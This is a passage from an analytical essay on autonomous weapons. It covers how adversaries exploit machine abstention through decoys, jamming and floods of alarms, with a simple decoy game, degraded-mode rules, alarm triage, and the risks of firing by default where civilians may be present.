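The closest real case of people exploiting machine abstention is civilian. In 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Cruise and Waymo cars. The software couldn't handle the cones, so each car stopped and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. This let people with no technical knowledge disable the cars.

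A cone costs a few dollars and takes seconds to place, while the operator may have to send someone to the car. The power cut in December 2025 accidentally caused similar stops on a larger scale. But the protesters could walk up to a parked or waiting car, which an enemy cannot do with a drone in flight. No comparable military case appears to be public, so although the cones show that the tactic can work, we cannot infer from them how often it would succeed in war.

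### A game with decoys

A small game shows how an enemy might choose its share of decoys. Suppose uncrewed objects approach a base, and the defence cannot tell real weapons from decoys. Nobody else is in the area. For each object, the defence either fires or holds fire, with the following losses.

| | Real weapon | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 4 |
| Hold fire | 10 | 0 |

Let q be the share of decoys. Firing at everything costs an average of 4q per object, and holding fire costs 10 × (1 − q). The defence picks the cheaper option, so the enemy does best where the two are equal:

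4q = 10 × (1 − q), so q = 10/14, or about 71%.

The expected loss is then 4 × 0.714, or about 2.9 per object, whichever option the defence picks. The defence should fire at everything if there are fewer decoys than this and hold fire if there are more. If it must commit to a policy before the enemy chooses the share of decoys, it can limit its expected loss to 2.9 per object by firing at a random 71% of objects.

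If 40% of incoming objects are decoys, as seen in Ukraine, the average loss per object would be 1.6 from firing at everything and 6 from holding fire. Ukraine's practice of engaging every drone fits that result, but the match proves little because the losses used here, 4 for firing at a decoy and 10 for letting a real drone through, are invented.

Now suppose the defence can refer an object to an operator who is always right, and each referral adds R to the loss. Referral helps against the enemy's best mix only if R is below 2.9. If R is 2, referral limits the expected loss to 2, and the enemy can force that loss with any share of decoys from 50% to 80%. If the operator is wrong about 10% of objects of each kind, those errors add about 0.6 to the expected loss from a referral, so R has to be below 2.3. If the operator is right only 58% of the time, like the participants who judged the difficult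 wildlife photographs, referral helps only if R is below about 0.5.

R also rises as the queue grows, so a large enough wave can push it above 2.9. Referring another object is then worse than either firing or holding fire. The system needs a rule, set before the wave arrives, for when to stop referring objects.

Cheaper ways to shoot help the defender. If firing at a decoy costs 1 instead of 4, the enemy's best share of decoys rises to 91%, but the defender's expected loss falls to 0.9. Interceptor drones, which Anokhin recommends, are one cheaper option. Helicopters are another, and Euromaidan Press reports that their crews typically need only two or three bursts of gunfire per Shahed. But helicopters can't fly near the front, where Russian air defences could shoot them down, and jet-powered drones are harder for interceptors to catch.

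### Degraded mode and the sanctuary objection

The most direct defense is to ensure that suspicious inputs never shut down the whole system. In a Modern War Institute article on recovery rules, Burak Oktenli considers the sanctuary objection, that an enemy could keep a weapon from attacking by jamming it continuously.

Oktenli answers that a jammed weapon with full permissions would still have poor data and would be allowed to act on them. He proposes a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful actions that designers agree on before the mission. A munition that is no longer allowed to attack could still navigate, watch, keep tracking a target, move to a better position, relay data or return to a set area. It could keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other kinds would require fresh confirmation from outside.

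This answer only reduces the value of a sanctuary, because a launcher that the munition can follow but not attack may still fire. The munition's track helps only if another weapon can use it in time, and jamming may block the message. Allowing the munition to attack when several sensors agree reduces the sanctuary's value further, but it adds cost and weight, and a good decoy might fool all the sensors.

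Using a jammer to create a sanctuary also puts the enemy at risk. The jammer has to transmit, which can reveal its position and may make it a target for the kind of missile used against radars. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can require fewer resources and be harder to locate. The rules for resuming after an alarm therefore matter here too.

### Managing a flood of alarms

Triage protects the most important cases. In the earlier example, where the operator takes proposed targets first, eight extra alarms an hour among the less urgent cases leave proposed targets waiting an average of 2.2 minutes, compared with 52 without triage. The less urgent cases wait about an hour, and they include alarms caused by adversarial patches that hide launchers. An enemy who learns the order of priority can also build decoys that people are likely to propose as targets.

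A limit on alarms per area keeps one valley from taking up all of the operator's time. If the eight extra alarms come from the same valley, the system could refer the first two each hour and combine the other six into a single case. If that case takes no longer than an ordinary one, the mean wait is about 8 minutes instead of 52. But the enemy could use up the limit with painted trailers and then drive a real launcher through. The operator should therefore be able to open the combined case, and the system should keep a record of every vehicle in it.

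A surge in alarms can also be a sign of enemy activity. Eight extra alarms across the whole fleet could be chance in any single hour, but if they continued at that rate for four hours, the total would be about 116 instead of 84, well outside the usual variation of about 9. Counting alarms by area reveals a surge faster. If a valley normally produces one alarm an hour at random, nine in an hour would happen by chance about once in a million hours. Someone could then send another drone or warn nearby units without judging each alarm.

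That warning can also mislead, because snow or a muddy convoy can cause the same jump in flags, and an enemy can stage a surge in one valley to draw drones away from another. A surge should bring in extra staff and sensors without taking them from quiet areas, and it should not be treated as proof of an attack.

Defaults that differ by weapon, as suggested earlier, also make it harder for one trick to work against every weapon. Odd paint that keeps a munition circling should not stop a ship from defending itself, and cheap drones that draw the ship's fire would not affect a munition looking for trucks. However, the enemy can match the trick to the weapon, and crews who move between systems have more rules to remember. Commanders should keep the exact thresholds secret but assume that the enemy will work out the defaults by watching what the weapons do.

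### Why less caution is no free remedy

A force flooded with alarms may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold or to let weapons fire when no operator answers. Both would shorten the queue, but a higher threshold also lets more manipulated inputs through. An enemy could set off many alarms to get the threshold raised, then send the inputs it wants the system to miss.

Firing by default is more dangerous when people may be present. Suppose that 1% of the unidentified objects in the game are civilian aircraft with people on board, and that shooting one down counts as a loss of 1,000. The average loss per object is then at least 10 if the defence fires at everything, and at most 9.9 if it holds fire on everything. Holding fire is therefore better whatever the share of decoys, even though it lets every real weapon through. A defence in this position needs a way to identify the civilian aircraft,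 such as a radio signal or a flight plan, before it can use a more aggressive default.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 show how such a default can fail in a sky full of friendly aircraft. On the ground, the legal duty to verify targets and to presume civilian status in case of doubt still applies when an enemy caused the doubt. A flood of alarms may reduce how much checking is feasible, but operators still cannot treat a bus as a military target just because nobody has checked it.

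A more aggressive default risks little more than wasted ammunition when a commander can be confident that no civilians or friendly forces are present, as with small fast objects approaching a warship far out at sea. Over a town, the force has to be more cautious, which requires more operators and sensors and means missing some targets.
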